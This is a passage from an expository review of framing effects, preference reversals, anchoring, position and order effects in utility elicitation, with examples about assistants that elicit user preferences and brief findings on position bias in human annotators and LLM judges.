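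In the cancer study, people liked surgery more in the positive wording, even though surgery carries the immediate risk. This is the reverse of the pattern in the disease problem, so it needs a slightly different explanation. Tversky and Kahneman's explanation is that cutting the risk of immediate death from 10% to 0% looks like a bigger improvement than raising survival from 90% to 100%. The value function is consistent with this. The first ten deaths have a value of 10^0.88 = 7.6, before any multiplier for losses, while going from 90 to 100 survivors adds only 5.1.

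### Choices, ratings and persuasion

Levin, Schneider and Gaeth sorted framing experiments into three types in 1998. The disease problem is an example of risky-choice framing, in which people choose between a sure option and a gamble. In attribute framing, people judge one thing described in positive or negative terms, such as ground beef that is "85% lean" or "15% fat". Goal framing is used to persuade people to do something, by describing either the benefits of doing it or the drawbacks of not doing it.

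Only risky-choice framing studies come close to measuring utility on the standard gamble scale. Even in these studies, each person typically answers a single bound query, which doesn't identify their indifference point. The figures of 0.42 and 0.17 are model predictions, not measurements. Attribute framing studies usually collect ratings of how good something seems, which don't measure the risk a person would take to get it. Goal framing studies measure attitudes, intentions and behaviour.

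Wording can change people's ratings more than their intentions. Kühberger cites a meta-analysis of 25 studies on food in which positive wording raised people's attitudes by 0.82 standard deviations but their intentions by only 0.05. If an assistant asks travellers to rate flights, the wording could therefore have a large effect on their ratings but hardly change what they buy. Goal framing may have little effect at all, since the meta-analyses find effects of around 0.1 standard deviations or none.

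Changing the verb in a question can also change which option people pick, even when the options stay the same. In *Choosing versus Rejecting* (1993), Eldar Shafir described two parents in a custody dispute. One was average in every respect. The other had a high income and a very close bond with the child, but also travelled a lot for work and had minor health problems. When asked which parent should get custody, 64% picked the second parent. When asked which parent should be denied custody, 55% picked the same one. If the verb made no difference, the two figures would add up to 100%, but they add up to 119%. Shafir argued that people look for good points when choosing and bad points when rejecting, and the second parent had more of both.

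The evidence for this effect is much weaker than for the one in the disease problem. Chandrashekar and colleagues repeated Shafir's eight problems with 1,026 people in 2021 and found a similar effect in two, the opposite effect in two and no effect in four. An app designer who lets people swipe away flights they dislike has some reason to check whether the swipes match ordinary choices, but can't assume the two will differ in the way Shafir predicted.

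### How large the effect is, and when it shrinks

Risky-choice framing has replicated very well, although the effect is usually smaller than in the original experiment. Across more than 40 studies modelled on the disease problem, 63% of people took the sure gain and 41% took the sure loss, a gap of 22 percentage points compared with Tversky and Kahneman's 50. Kühberger estimates the effect at about 0.6 standard deviations. The Many Labs project, which repeated the experiment at many sites and pooled the results, found a similar effect, as did a study of over 100,000 people from 49 countries. Familiarity with the problem doesn't seem to reduce the effect. In *Online panels in social science research*, about a quarter of the workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk had seen the disease problem before, and the effect was the same size for them.

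The usual sure option mentions only the 200 people saved or only the 400 who die, while the gamble states both possibilities. Changing the verb therefore also changes which information the sure option leaves out. The newest large experiment, *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete* (DeKay, 2026), separates the two by varying which halves of each option people saw. Its 1,697 American adults each made four choices, about a disease, a drought, an investment and a wildfire.

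| What the descriptions include | Chose the gamble, gain wording | Chose the gamble, loss wording |
|---|---|---|
| Standard version | 23.8% | 47.5% |
| Both options described in full | 25.0% | 34.9% |

Even in the standard version, just over half of those who read the loss wording chose the sure option, so the wording changed many answers without reversing the majority. Full descriptions cut the gap between the two wordings from 24 percentage points to 10. Most earlier studies had found that full descriptions removed the gap entirely, but those studies typically had fewer than 100 people in the relevant comparison. In Bradley–Terry terms, the remaining gap is about 0.5, as large as the bias that misled the system in the two-flight example.

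Leaving out part of an outcome can affect choices more than changing the verb that describes it. Among people who read only about lives, crops, money or animals being "saved" or "not saved", 11% took the gamble when DeKay mentioned only the good part of the sure option and only the bad part of the gamble. That rose to 62% when DeKay instead mentioned only the bad part of the sure option and only the good part of the gamble.

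Prospect theory has no rule for such partial descriptions. Fuzzy-trace theory handles them better by assuming that people reduce the options to their gist, so they prefer "some people are saved" to "some are saved or none are", and "some die or none do" to "some die". In a rival account, people compare how positive or negative each description sounds. DeKay found that the best predictor was a version of this account in which "400 will not be saved" sounds less bad than "no one will be saved". None of the other models he tested explained why a gap remains when both options are fully described.

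The cancer result also depends on how people read the numbers. Macchi and Zulato (2021), in *Numbers do not add up!*, repeated the experiment with 150 students of medicine, statistics and other subjects. With the survival wording, 81% chose surgery, compared with 20% with the mortality wording, an even larger gap than in the original. But some students complained about the arithmetic because they had read the cumulative figures "10 die, 32 die, 66 die" as separate groups and counted 108 deaths among 100 patients. When Macchi and Zulato gave the deaths in each period separately, as 10, 22 and 34, the framing effect disappeared. Students who counted 108 deaths had misunderstood the facts, so their choices don't show how they value the treatment's actual outcomes.

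There is less evidence of framing effects outside the laboratory. Siminoff and Fetting, in *Effects of outcome framing on treatment decisions*, studied the decisions of 100 breast cancer patients and found no significant link between how physicians framed the outcomes and which treatment the patients chose. However, the physicians tended to frame outcomes in similar ways, so there was little variation to compare. In experiments with money, Kühberger and colleagues found the usual framing effect for larger payoffs, real or hypothetical, but not for small ones, where people took the gamble. Attribute framing has less effect when people can try the product instead of only reading about it. No personality trait or thinking style reliably protects people against framing effects.

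### When the wording carries information

Tversky and Kahneman regard a framing effect as a failure of rationality because the two descriptions are logically equivalent. McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2025), in *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes*, object that logical equivalence is not enough to make it one. People usually have a reason for their choice of words, and listeners pick up on it, which Sher and McKenzie called information leakage. For example, a doctor who describes a treatment by its 85% survival rate rather than its 15% death rate may well think that 85% is good compared with the alternatives.

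In a 2006 experiment, each participant received a full cup of water and an empty one, and was asked to pour water from one into the other and set either "a half-empty cup" or "a half-full cup" on the edge of the table. Those asked for "a half-empty cup" more often chose the cup that had been full. Both cups held the same amount, but the phrase suggested that the cup had once been full. Speakers' wording also varied with the background facts. When describing a research team to a manager, people were more likely to mention how many successes it had if the team was strong than if it was weak.

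Leong and colleagues (2017) linked these inferences to the framing effect. One group rated a basketball player more highly after reading that he "made 40% of shots" than after reading that he "missed 60%". A second group estimated what percentage of shots a typical player makes, and those who had read "made" gave lower estimates. A third group saw both of the player's percentages, along with an estimate from someone in the second group. They rated him more highly if that person had read "made", although they had never seen that wording alone themselves. The framing effect was much smaller among basketball experts, who already know how often players score, but they showed the usual effect when rating a medical treatment.

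If this is what happens, the respondent is not making a mistake, because the wording changed their beliefs about the outcome and their valuation changed to match. The mistake is the system's assumption that both wordings describe the same outcome to the person reading them. But the respondent's inference is reliable only if the choice of wording depends on the outcome. In an experiment, the wording is assigned at random, and a travel app might show "80% on time" for every flight because a designer preferred it to "20% late". A traveller who concludes from this wording that a flight is unusually punctual is reasoning sensibly but may still choose the wrong flight.

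Leakage explains attribute framing well, but McKenzie and colleagues concede that nobody has established it for risky choices. In the disease problem, the descriptions of both programs use the same verb. If "saved" conveys approval, it should make both the sure program and the gamble more appealing, unless something makes it favour one of them.

### "At least 200"

David Mandel objects that the two sure programs in the disease problem are equal only if "200 people will be saved" means exactly 200 and "400 people will die" means exactly 400. If the numbers mean "at least", more than 200 people might be saved under the first program, and more than 400 might die under the second. Someone who reads them this way should prefer the first program to the second, and can consistently choose the sure program when the options are described as lives saved and the gamble when they are described as deaths.

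Mandel (2015), in *Communicating numeric quantities in context*, reports a 2014 experiment in which respondents made a choice about the fate of 600 people at risk in a war zone. When asked afterwards how they had understood the number in the sure option, 64% said "at least" that many, 30% said "exactly" and 6% said "at most". The framing effect appeared only among those who had read it as "at least". When the sure option also mentioned the rest of the 600, the share reading it as "at least" fell to 24%, and the effect disappeared.

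Simmons and Nelson (2013), in *Exactly*, tested the "at least" reading by adding the word "exactly" to the sure option. Mandel had done the same with about 38 people per condition and found a smaller gap, 59% against 43%, although the reduction was not statistically significant. With about 98 people per condition, Simmons and Nelson found a strong framing effect. Their colleague Uri Simonsohn had used "exactly" in class for years, and in the latest 250 answers, 63% chose to save 200 for sure while 25% chose to let 400 die. McKenzie and colleagues add that framing effects also occur in gambles for money, where "at least" is an implausible reading. DeKay's full descriptions also rule out that reading, and a gap of 10 points remained.

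The "at least" reading probably explains some of the answers to the standard question, but not all of them. Mandel's split between readers is weaker evidence than it looks, because people explained their reading only after choosing, and some may have fitted the explanation to the choice. People who read the numbers as "at least" made no error, and a clearer question would fix the problem for them, but people who read the numbers as exact and still switched violated description invariance.

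### Is switching always an error?

McKenzie and colleagues argue that even this violation need not be a mistake, because many people have no exact ranking of the options. Someone might value a hat at between $10 and $20 without having an exact price above which they wouldn't buy it. If a person can't rank the programs because they are too close or too different, choosing one today and the other tomorrow doesn't contradict any preference they hold. In that case, the system makes the error by turning the answer into a precise utility.

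In 1984, Kahneman and Tversky replied to critics who denied that switching was an error. They wrote that people who see their conflicting answers are puzzled and want to be consistent, but they gave no figures. Deborah Frisch found in 1993 that, among people who had switched on the disease problem, 69% in one experiment and 47% in another thought they should have treated the two versions alike. In McKenzie and colleagues' study, about 20% of respondents switched when they saw both versions. Those who switched rated doing so as fairly reasonable, with an average of 1.3 on a scale from −3 to 3, and hearing the arguments for and against barely changed their minds.

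Switching is harder to defend when it leaves people with a worse option. Tversky and Kahneman asked 150 people to make two decisions together, one between a sure gain of $240 and a 25% chance of winning $1,000, and the other between a sure loss of $750 and a 75% chance of losing $1,000. The sure gain and the risky loss were chosen together by 73% of people. This combination gives a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. The opposite choices, which only 3% made, give a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, which is $10 better whatever happens. When Tversky and Kahneman showed 86 other people the combined gambles, all of them chose the better one.

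McKenzie and colleagues accept that this is an error but doubt that it often arises in everyday life. An assistant that asks about possible gains on one screen and losses on another, and then acts on both answers, would recreate the conditions for it.

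## Why do different kinds of question give different utilities?

Framing experiments vary only how the options are described, but answers also change when only the type of question changes. Someone can choose one gamble over another and then, an hour later, put a higher price on the one they turned down. This violates procedure invariance, the assumption that different valid ways of asking reveal the same preference.

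### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, made up pairs of bets with nearly equal average winnings. One pair looked like this:

- a safe bet, with a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1 (worth $3.95 on average)
- a long shot, with a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2 (worth $3.94 on average).

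In the first experiment, 173 students chose which bet in each pair they would rather play. About an hour later, they saw the bets one at a time and named the lowest price at which they would sell a ticket to play each one. Anyone with a fixed utility for each bet should ask more for the bet they chose in each pair.

The students chose the safe bet about half the time, but in 83% of those cases they later put a higher price on the long shot. Of the students, 127 (73%) did this for every safe bet they had chosen. When they chose the long shot, they later put a higher price on the safe bet only 6% of the time. Lichtenstein and Slovic found that careless answering alone couldn't produce these figures. The students also reported equally strong preferences whether or not they went on to reverse them.

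The effect persisted when people played for real money. In a slower version of the experiment, fourteen students answered every question three times and then played the bets on a roulette wheel. Six always reversed their preference after choosing the safe bet, and another five sometimes did. In *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, Lichtenstein and Slovic found the same pattern among patrons of a Las Vegas casino, even for bets that lose money on average.

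Reversals were less common when students named the highest price they would pay for a bet than when they named the lowest price they would sell it for. Expected utility theory implies the opposite, because it allows some reversals with buying prices, since paying for a bet lowers every possible outcome, but none with selling prices.

### Why the prize counts for more in a price

Lichtenstein and Slovic argue that people who price a bet start from the amount they could win and adjust it downwards, but not far enough. The $4 prize needs hardly any adjustment, while the $16 prize needs a lot. One student defended his price for a bet by pointing out that it was less than half the prize, although he had only a 7 in 36 chance of winning.

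Scale compatibility, a more general version of this idea, means that information counts for more when it is in the same units as the answer. Slovic, Griffin and Tversky tested it in *Compatibility Effects in Judgment and Choice*, using a task without gambling. They gave 77 students two facts about each of 12 large companies, its market value in dollars the year before and its current rank by profit. Half the students predicted each company's market value in dollars, and the other half predicted its rank by market value. The dollar figure received 64% of the weight in the dollar predictions and 32% in the rank predictions.

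Insufficient adjustment probably contributes to this, but it can't explain all of it. In another study, students only had to pick which of two people would do better in a history course, so they had no number to adjust. Students asked who would get the higher grade picked the person with the better grade in another course 56% of the time, compared with 49% for students asked who would have the higher class rank. The effect is small, but it suggests that people pay more attention to information in the same units as the question.

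The prominence effect is the tendency for the most important attribute to count for more in a choice than in a question that asks for a number. Tversky and colleagues demonstrated it with two road safety programs for a country with about 600 traffic deaths a year. One would reduce deaths to 500 at a cost of $55 million, and the other to 570 at a cost of $12 million. About two thirds of respondents chose the program that saved more lives. In a matching task, other respondents filled in a missing figure to make the two programs equally attractive. Only 4% of their answers implied a preference for the program that saved more lives.

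The more expensive program costs $43 million more and saves 70 more people, or about $614,000 per additional life saved. A system would infer from the choices that most people value a life at more than that, but from the matching answers that almost nobody does. Fischer and Hawkins (1993), in *Strategy Compatibility, Scale Compatibility, and the Prominence Effect*, found that ratings fall between choices and matching answers. In their interpretation, a qualitative question such as a choice encourages people to choose the option that is better on the most important attribute, while a quantitative question makes them trade the attributes off.

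In these explanations, the question changes how much weight people give each attribute. Mellers, Ordonez and Birnbaum (1992) found data that a changing-weights theory couldn't fit, and proposed that the question changes how people combine the attributes. In some conditions, people seemed to add probability and value when rating a bet's attractiveness, but multiply them when pricing it.

People can reverse their order of preference just by adding probability and prize when they rate a bet and multiplying them when they price it. In a hypothetical example, a safe bet offers a 35/36 chance of winning $4 and a long shot offers an 11/36 chance of winning $16. The example ignores losses and scores each prize as its dollar amount divided by 20. Adding gives 0.97 + 0.20 = 1.17 for the safe bet and 0.31 + 0.80 = 1.11 for the long shot, so the safe bet gets the better rating. Multiplying gives 0.19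 for the safe bet and 0.24 for the long shot, so the long shot gets the higher price. Only the rule for combining probability and prize has changed, so a system that corrected for the reversal by reducing the weight on money would be correcting the wrong thing.

### Asking for an amount or for a probability

Utility measurement has a version of the same problem. An analyst can measure how someone values money under risk in two ways. One is to fix the gamble and ask what sure amount would be equally good (the certainty equivalent). The other is to fix the sure amount and ask what probability would make the gamble equally good (the probability equivalent). The standard gamble uses the second method.

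In 1985, John Hershey and Paul Schoemaker tested whether the two kinds of question agree by using people's answers to one to set up the other. Suppose a respondent says that a 50% chance of $200 is worth $100 for sure. In a later session, the analyst asks what chance of $200 would be as good as $100 for sure. A consistent respondent would say 50%. Many people gave a different probability, and with gains it tended to be higher, which makes them look more averse to risk.

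One explanation is that the sure $100 becomes the reference point once the question states it, as the business-class seat did in the earlier standard gamble. By the same arithmetic, someone who values money in proportion to its amount but counts losses double would need a 67% chance of the $200 to give up the $100. This person therefore gives $100 a utility of 0.67 when asked for a probability, but 0.5 when asked for an amount. An assistant choosing for them between $100 and a 60% chance of $200 would take the $100 if it had asked for a probability, and the gamble if it had asked for an amount.

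### Three values for one illness

Health economists compare treatments using utilities, which they have three common ways of eliciting. The table shows one person's hypothetical answers about a chronic illness that limits walking and causes moderate pain.

| Format | What the respondent does | Answer | Stated utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating scale | Marks the illness on a line from 0 (dead) to 100 (full health) | 60 | 0.60 |
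| Time trade-off | Says how many healthy years are as good as ten years with the illness | 6.4 years | 0.64 |
| Standard gamble | Gives the chance of full health, otherwise immediate death, that is as good as living with the illness | 82% | 0.82 |

The numbers are invented, but their order is typical. The standard gamble usually gives the highest value and the rating scale the lowest.

The time trade-off and standard gamble answers could both come from a person who thinks a year with the illness is worth 0.7 of a healthy year. In the time trade-off, this person gives up healthy years at the end of life, and people often care less about distant years. If each year counts 5% less than the one before, ten years with the illness are worth 6.4 healthy years instead of 7. In the standard gamble, the person risks the life they already have. If they weigh that loss twice as heavily as an equal gain,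 they need a chance p of full health for which p × 0.3 = (1 − p) × 2 × 0.7, which gives p = 0.82.

A rating requires no sacrifice of either kind. People who rate several illnesses on the same line also tend to spread their marks along it, so the rating of one illness depends partly on which others are on the page.

The choice of question format can decide whether a treatment looks affordable. Health economists measure benefits in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), where one year in full health counts as 1. A cure that lasts ten years gains 3.6 QALYs by the time trade-off and 1.8 by the standard gamble. If it costs $90,000, the cost per QALY is $25,000 by the time trade-off and $50,000 by the standard gamble.

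Han Bleichrodt argued in 2002 that the standard gamble is biased upwards overall, because people weight probabilities unevenly and are loss averse. The time trade-off has biases in both directions, which may partly cancel. This gives some reason to trust the time trade-off more, but the argument depends on a theory of how people answer, and the biases need not cancel for any particular patient.

### Weights that depend on the list

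A system that scores flights or apartments as a weighted sum also needs a weight for each attribute. Splitting an attribute into parts tends to raise the total weight people give it. *Anchoring Bias in Value Function Elicitation Within Multiattribute Value Theory* (Sun, Kroesen and Rezaei, 2025) reports that Jacobi and Hobbs explained this in 2007 as insufficient adjustment from equal weights. In their account, people start by giving every item on the list the same weight and then don't move far enough towards what they actually think.

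Suppose a traveller would, on reflection, give comfort a weight of 0.3 and price 0.7, but starts from equal weights and moves only halfway towards those values. If the list has two items, comfort and price, comfort starts at 0.5 and ends at 0.4. If the designer lists seat, legroom and food separately, the three comfort items start with a combined weight of 0.75 and end at 0.525. Comfort now outweighs price, even though the traveller's opinions haven't changed.

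People also adjust their weights too little when the range of outcomes changes, as Rüdiger von Nitzsch and Martin Weber found in 1993. In a weighted sum, the weight of price depends on the difference between the lowest and highest prices on offer, so the question "How important is price to you?" has no definite answer unless that range is specified. Suppose fares run from $180 to $300, delays run from zero to three hours, and a traveller would pay $120 to avoid a three-hour delay. Price and punctuality should then have equal weights. If fares run up to $420 instead, price should get two thirds of the weight. If the traveller still calls the two equally important, the system's weights will imply that they would pay $240 to avoid the same delay.

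### A suggested starting point

Even with the right weights, the system still has to find out how value changes between the worst and best level of each attribute. One common method is midvalue splitting. For rents between €700 and €1,500, the analyst looks for the rent x at which a drop from €1,500 to x is worth as much to the respondent as a drop from x to €700. That rent gets a value of 0.5. Splitting each half the same way gives the rents with values of 0.25 and 0.75.

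The analyst usually opens by suggesting a value for x, and Sun and colleagues tested whether this suggestion affects the answer. Their 320 participants, recruited online in six European countries, imagined choosing an apartment based on rent and distance from work. Before naming their own midpoint for rent, the low-anchor group considered €860 and then €1,020 as possible midpoints, while the high-anchor group considered €1,340 and then €1,180. Two counter-anchoring groups saw one low and one high suggestion, in opposite orders, and a fifth group saw none. The commuting questions used the same design.

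The experimenters also had to keep the weights on rent and commute from affecting the results. They made the two weights equal by narrowing the range of rents or distances until the respondent was indifferent between the cheapest apartment with the longest commute and the most expensive one with the shortest. Each respondent then described a third apartment, with an intermediate rent and commute, that was as good as the other two. If all the answers were consistent, the third apartment would have a value of exactly 0.5.

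| Suggestions | Rent midpoint | Commute midpoint | Value of third apartment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| None | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.54 |
| Low, then high | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.54 |
| High, then low | 0.46 | 0.40 | 0.56 |
| High | 0.49 | 0.45 | 0.59 |

The midpoints run from 0 at the lowest rent or distance to 1 at the highest. The gap between the low-anchor and high-anchor groups is equivalent to about €56 in rent and about three quarters of a kilometre in commuting distance. These effects are medium-sized (0.59 and 0.42 standard deviations) but small compared with the framing effect in the disease problem. Still, a shift of 0.07 in an apartment's overall value could easily change which of several similar apartments ranks first.

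The method includes a consistency check in which respondents judge whether the two middle steps are worth the same. The check can't detect this bias, because a respondent whose midpoints have all shifted in the same direction still passes.

Sun and colleagues conclude that avoiding anchors and using opposing ones both reduce the bias. For rent, the no-anchor group and the two counter-anchoring groups fell between the low-anchor and high-anchor groups, and didn't differ significantly from each other. But for commuting, the two counter-anchoring groups were level with the low-anchor group or slightly below it, and the differences among the five groups fell just short of significance.

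Answers in the middle are not necessarily more accurate, though. Respondents had described the third apartment as equal to the other two, so its value should have been 0.5, yet it averaged significantly more than that in every group, including the one without suggestions. The low-anchor group came closest to 0.5, so judged by the respondents' own earlier statements, a low suggestion led to slightly more accurate answers than no suggestion. Sun and colleagues accept that there is no true value function to compare the answers with, because people construct these preferences as they answer.

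Many people also found the task hard. The researchers excluded 84 of the 404 people who completed the questionnaire because they gave midpoints outside the range or the same number three times.

### Prices that ignore the other options

One question format might give steadier answers than the others. Lee, Mazar and Morewedge (2026), in *Why Context Influences Preferences Elicited with Willingness to Pay Less Than Preferences*, report 22 studies comparing ordinary choices with prices, meaning the most people would pay for each option or the least they would accept for it. They counted the option people priced higher as the preferred one, then changed a feature of the situation that shouldn't matter to a person with stable preferences.

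| Preferred option | Change in the situation | Choice | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three macarons a week later over two now | Both deliveries move about a year into the future | 43% → 88% | 76% → 88% |
| The better of two real lottery tickets | "Which would you get?" instead of "Which would you give up?" | 58% → 93% | 90% → 93% |
| A larger apartment over one closer to work | A third, slightly larger apartment with a very long walk to work joins the list | 51% → 79% | 82% → 80% |

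Choices moved a lot in all three cases, and prices moved little or not at all. In the lottery case, 42% of people gave up a ticket that paid $1.18 on average for one that paid $0.25. Some of them may have misread the question, since it is hard to see why so many would do this knowingly.

Lee and colleagues propose that asking for a price makes people think of what similar things cost elsewhere. Someone choosing between two apartments compares them with each other and with the others on the list, but someone naming a rent also thinks about what apartments of that size usually cost. Those outside comparisons weaken the effect of the list.

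This predicts that prices will be steadier only if at least one attribute is closely related to market prices. In one experiment, respondents saw apartments described by two numbers. The first was always the length of the walk to work. The second had the same values in both versions of the experiment, but was described either as months since the last renovation, which affects rents, or as minutes to a supermarket, which affects them much less.

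With the renovation label, adding a third apartment raised the share of people who chose the target apartment from 19% to 43%, but the share who would pay more for it did not change significantly (44% to 39%). With the supermarket label, the share who chose it rose from 49% to 65% and the share who would pay more for it rose from 48% to 57%. These two increases did not differ significantly.

Lee and colleagues also told British participants that rents in an American city averaged either $1.50 or $3.00 per square foot. The median rent people would pay for the larger apartment was $950 at the lower figure and $1,725 at the higher one, but just as many people chose it in both cases. This fits the idea that people consult market prices when they name a price and mostly ignore them when they choose.

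This steadiness doesn't extend to the disease problem, where neither lives nor probabilities have a market price. When respondents said what share of its budget a government should pay for each program, the usual framing effect remained. The steadiness also applies only to which option gets the higher price, and the amounts still vary with the question. People asked for more to sell a lottery ticket than they would pay to buy it. Gao and Jung's *All Roads Lead to Rome?* found across five studies with 2,941 people that respondents state a lower willingness to pay when they work through a list of prices than when they fill in a number.

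Money may not be essential either. In another of Lee and colleagues' experiments, people stated how many hours of community service a month they would do in exchange for each apartment, and the extra apartment had no significant effect on their answers. Lee and colleagues suggest that people convert hours into money using their wages, but did not test this directly.

More consistent answers are not always closer to what a person wants. In one study, people compared a five-star restaurant 25 minutes away with a four-star restaurant 15 minutes away. A third of them chose the closer one, but only 2% would pay more for dinner there. Someone who would rather eat nearby tonight might still put a higher price on the five-star dinner, because five-star dinners cost more. An assistant that relied on the prices people gave would get very consistent answers, but it would book the farther restaurant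 for some people who preferred the closer one.

### Asking the respondent to settle it

One way to try to settle which of two conflicting answers is right is to ask the person who gave them. Lichtenstein and Slovic did this with 11 of the 14 students who had played for real money. They pointed out the inconsistency, called it irrational if the student didn't resolve it, and finally showed that it could cost the student money.

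Lichtenstein and Slovic published part of an interview with a student who had chosen the safe bet over the long shot all three times. His final prices were 550 points for the long shot and 400 for the safe bet. By his own answers, he should be willing to buy the long shot for 550 points, swap it for the safe bet he prefers, and sell that for 400. He would end up with no bet and 150 fewer points, and could then make the same trades again.

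Six of the 11 students changed an answer after a little persuasion, and three more changed one after hearing how they could lose points this way. The other two refused, insisting that both answers reflected how they felt. The students who gave in may have wanted to be consistent, but an experimenter had also just urged them to change their answers, so it isn't obvious that the revised answers are the real ones.

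One student said that when he had to pick between the bets, he took the one more likely to win him points. He valued the long shot differently when he saw it alone, "because it wasn't being compared with something". Another said he had used two different models, but that the mismatch wasn't too important because "in terms of just betting, they're sound enough". An assistant placing a single bet for him would have to follow either his choice or his price, and neither the experiment nor the interview shows which is his true preference.

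## How do the order of questions and the other options shown change the answers?

The student who valued the long shot differently when he saw it alone was reacting to what else was on the page. Whenever an assistant asks a question, it also decides where each option appears on the screen, which questions come before it, and which other options to show. None of these choices would affect the answers of someone with a fixed utility function.

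### Left, right, first, last

Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson found a position effect in 1977 when they asked 52 passers-by which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people picked the rightmost almost four times as often as the leftmost. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when asked directly, nearly everyone denied that it had affected their choice.

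People don't always favour the option on the right. *Right-side Bias in Choosing an Item from Identical Objects* lists experiments with pens, chewing gum and pictures of faces in which people preferred the middle. In a British online survey described in *A simple satisficing model*, the share of choices tended to fall from the leftmost option to the rightmost, and fell further when there were more options. That would happen if people read from left to right and chose the first option that was good enough.

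Paid annotators of AI outputs may have a mild version of the bias. In the pairwise comparisons that Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) collected for *HelpSteer2-Preference*, the second response won 41.6% of tasks and the first won 36.5%, an advantage of about 0.13 in the logistic formula. Annotators may favour what they read last, but stronger models may also have written more of the second responses. Most of the gap (3.7 of the 5.1 percentage points) came from tasks where the winner was only "slightly better", which is where a small bias should matter most.

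Position also affects the language models that developers use as judges in place of people. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) gave twelve such judges the same pairs of responses in both orders. On average, the judges kept their verdict in only 64.8% of comparisons. In 15.0% they chose whichever response came first, and in 4.2% whichever came second. But the three models in *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) favoured the second response, so no single correction would work for all judges.

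### A first number that sets the level

In *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003), Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec asked 55 business students whether they would buy each of six products for a dollar amount equal to the last two digits of their social security number. The students then named the most they would pay, knowing that they might have to buy one of the products. Those with numbers in the top fifth offered an average of $56 for a cordless keyboard, compared with $16 for those in the bottom fifth. Yet more than 95% of the students valued the keyboard above a cordless trackball, so they knew which product they preferred even though they had no fixed dollar value for either.

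People might have taken the number as a hint about quality, so the later experiments used an unpleasant high-pitched sound, played through headphones, that the students could fully sample beforehand. In one experiment, 90 students named the smallest payment they would accept to hear it again for 100, 300 and 600 seconds. Half priced the shortest sound first, and half priced the longest first.

| Order | First price | Second price | Third price |
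|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest to longest | $3.78 (100 seconds) | $5.56 (300 seconds) | $7.15 (600 seconds) |
| Longest to shortest | $5.16 (600 seconds) | $3.65 (300 seconds) | $2.01 (100 seconds) |

The first prices are fairly close, given that one sound lasted six times as long as the other. The students then adjusted sensibly from their first price, so those who began with the shortest sound asked 52% more for the same 300 seconds. Each group's average prices rise with duration, as they would if they reflected a real valuation. A system therefore couldn't detect the problem from one group's answers alone.

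The first number also affected answers more than later ones did. In another experiment, students considered payments of 10, 50 and 90 cents for three different sounds, in rising or falling order, and named their own price after each. For the third sound, students who started at 10 cents asked for 45 cents, although they had just considered 90, while those who started at 90 and had just considered 10 asked for 63. Ariely and colleagues infer that people treat their first answer as a precedent and keep later answers consistent with it.

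The size of the effect is uncertain. Zacharias Maniadis, Fabio Tufano and John List repeated one of the sound experiments in 2014 and found a much smaller effect that was not statistically significant. An earlier study by Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Maniadis found only weak anchoring for ordinary goods and lotteries. An assistant should expect a first number to affect what people will pay, but not to triple it.

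### Approaching a utility from above

Even an assistant that never suggests a price has to choose the first probability in a standard gamble and how to change it. *The Effect of Search Procedures on Utility Elicitations* (Lenert, Cher and colleagues, 1998) compared two ways of changing it, using computer programs that were otherwise identical. In titration, the program moves the probability in one direction by small steps until the respondent's choice changes. In ping-pong, it alternates between high and low probabilities that gradually converge. Healthy volunteers valued life with complications of Gaucher's disease, an inherited disorder that can cause anaemia and bone pain.

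Titration gave utilities 0.10 to 0.15 higher than the other procedure, for both the standard gamble and the time trade-off. Over ten years of illness, that is a difference of 1 to 1.5 QALYs. The gap remained when the volunteers repeated the task in the second and third weeks, and the two procedures showed no sign of converging on a single "true" utility.

People may have a range of acceptable answers instead of a single indifference point. Suppose someone is unsure anywhere between 0.60 and 0.85. If a program uses titration, starting at a 100% chance of a cure and working down, the person first hesitates at 0.85, and the program may record that value. A program that uses ping-pong, alternating between high and low values, will probably end near the middle, at about 0.72. The halving method in many elicitation systems resembles ping-pong, so its utilities may not be comparable with those from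 a clinic that uses titration.

### Moral dilemmas, and people who know them well

Philosophers who specialise in ethics have thought about some dilemmas for years, so earlier questions should affect their answers less. Schwitzgebel and Cushman tested this in *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015) with 497 people who had graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 who had graduate degrees in other fields. Participants judged cases in which a runaway boxcar is about to kill five people. In Switch, someone diverts it to a sidetrack, where it kills one person. In Push, someone shoves a hiker with a heavy backpack into its path.

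On a scale from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad), Switch averaged 3.2 when it came first and 4.2 when it followed Push or a similar case with a trapdoor, which moved it from the good side of neutral to the bad side. Push's average hardly changed, at 5.5 when it came first and 5.2 when it came second. People who have just condemned pushing the hiker may feel obliged to judge the switch more harshly, much as the first price people give constrains the prices they give later.

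Question order affected the philosophers' answers at least as much as the other academics'. The effect was no smaller among those who specialised in ethics or had a stable opinion beforehand. Half the participants had to wait 15 seconds and consider other versions of each case before answering. They took about twice as long as the rest, but the order effect was the same size.

The evidence that order changes people's general principles is weaker. The doctrine of double effect holds that killing someone as a means is worse than killing them as a side effect. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, found that philosophers were more likely to endorse this doctrine if they had seen Switch first (62% against 46%). In the 2015 study, which was not an exact repeat, the difference disappeared (59% against 62%).

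### Good news last

Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn's belief-adjustment model (1992) describes a running judgment that people revise with each new item. Let S be the current judgment, from 0 to 1, and s the strength of the new item, from −1 to 1. In a simple version,

new S = S + (1 − S) × s for a favourable item, and new S = S + S × s for an unfavourable one.

Bad news therefore lowers a high opinion more than a low one, and good news raises a high opinion less than a low one. Ibrahim and Shehata (1993), in *Information Sequence, Response Mode and Asset Valuation Judgment*, describe this as a contrast or surprise effect. The full model adds parameters for how sensitive someone is to good and bad news, and allows people to compare each item with a reference point other than zero, as in the equation that *A Pragmatic Account of the Weak Evidence Effect* gives for models of this type.

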